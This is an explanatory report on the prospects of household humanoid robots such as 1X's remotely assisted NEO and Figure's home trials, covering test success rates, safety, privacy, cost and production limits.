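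1X opened a factory in California in April 2026 that can make 10,000 robots a year, and the company plans to raise its capacity to more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. The first robots went to its own laboratory and to homes for internal testing. According to Market Business News, 1X was still taking pre-orders in October 2026 and promising to start American deliveries before the end of the year. Few customers, if any, can have used the robot much by October.

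Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that 1X's home robot NEO will be able to do only basic chores alone when its first owners receive it. In 1X's videos, NEO waters a plant, puts dishes away and carries a mug to the kitchen. The company will block cooking at first. For unfamiliar jobs, a 1X employee in the United States sees through the robot's cameras and steers it with a virtual reality headset. Each session also provides data for training the robot's AI.

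Early press tests of NEO were discouraging. When The Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot in October 2025, a person steered it throughout. Smartmania reports that in one of the first press trials, with a person steering, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

A person was controlling the robot, so these slow times are due to its body and the remote controls, not to a lack of intelligence. An AI that steered NEO as well as 1X's staff do would be far more useful than NEO's present software, but it might be no faster than the staff. The hardware has since improved. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes hands with artificial tendons, touch sensors and adjustable grip strength, though Vargas says that reliable autonomy is still missing.

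The best evidence on autonomous housework is still Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robot succeeded in 56% of 420 attempts (Леви, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*). Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys into a basket, with a minute allowed per toy, or fold each towel within three minutes so that its corners nearly met. An attempt failed if the robot completed only part of the task or if a person had to step in for safety.

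These rules are strict for a company testing its own product. But if the robot had a 56% chance of completing each chore, a family that gave it three chores a day would find all three done on only about 18% of days.

When Rivière and Denain reviewed six household tasks in February 2026, nobody had shown a robot cleaning a whole kitchen, making a pasta dish, or taking a rubbish bag out of its bin and tying it. They judged folding laundry and tidying a bedroom closest to practical use. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time, but an inside-out T-shirt took them about 20 times as long as a person.

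### Why homes are harder than factories

A factory owner can keep the lighting constant, put each part in the same place every time and keep people out of the robot's way, but homes differ from one another and change every day. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying a new duvet or saucepans.

Differences between homes may be manageable. Physical Intelligence trained one of its models on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes the model did nearly as well as one trained in those homes. Figure also collects videos of daily life from more than 86,000 people a week. The company says this adds about 35 minutes of video every second, or about 2,100 years of video per year. At that rate, collecting Goldberg's 100,000 years of data would take almost half a century, and ordinary video lacks the motor commands that robots need. But the collection is already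 far larger than the robot data he described in 2025.

Safety is harder to guarantee in a home than in a factory. BMW put barriers around Figure's robot, but a family can't fence off its kitchen. Gulf News lists children, pets, stairs and hot appliances among the things a home robot would have to cope with every day. Families could tolerate a robot that drops one towel in a hundred, but not one that falls on a toddler once in 10,000 hours. At that rate, a million robots each working four hours a day would cause 400 such accidents daily.

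Privacy is another difficulty. 1X says that its staff can connect to the robot only with the owner's permission, that it will blur people in the camera images and that owners can put rooms off limits. As Smartmania notes, blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and the robot can't clean rooms it isn't allowed to enter. Human-level AI could replace the remote staff, so no stranger would need to watch and help would be available at any hour, but the robot would still have cameras in the home.

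A robot also has less paid work to replace in a home. A subscription to the NEO robot costs about $115 a week. If it saved a family ten hours of housework a week, it would cost $11.50 for each hour saved, a little less than the lowest-paid American labourers earn. If it saved five hours, it would cost $23. A robot's speed matters less at home than in a factory, because it can fold laundry while everyone is out. But a factory that keeps a robot busy day and night can pay far more for it, so while robots are scarce, most will probably go to firms.

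### What AI could change without new equipment

Human-level AI could reach most homes immediately through phones and computers. It could plan meals around what is in the fridge, teach a child algebra, manage the household's bills or find out why the boiler keeps switching off. If the owner pointed a phone's camera at a leaking tap, AI could talk them through the repair, as Forethought imagines it directing factory workers. It could also better run heating and appliances that are already connected to the internet, and improve robots that families have already bought, since an overnight software update can enable every NEO to do a new chore.

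These changes might matter a great deal to people, but somebody in the house would still have to cook, clean and fold laundry. A machine would need arms to take over that work. Factories could plausibly make about 7.5 million humanoid robots in total by the end of 2030. Even if all of them went to American homes, fewer than 6% of the country's more than 130 million households could have one.

New heating, wiring and plumbing also need building work. AI could choose a heat pump, size the radiators and prepare the permit application in an afternoon. Someone would still have to lift the floorboards, and a tenant would need the landlord's agreement first. Until robots can do this work in cramped old houses, the number of plumbers and electricians will limit how many homes can be refitted each year.
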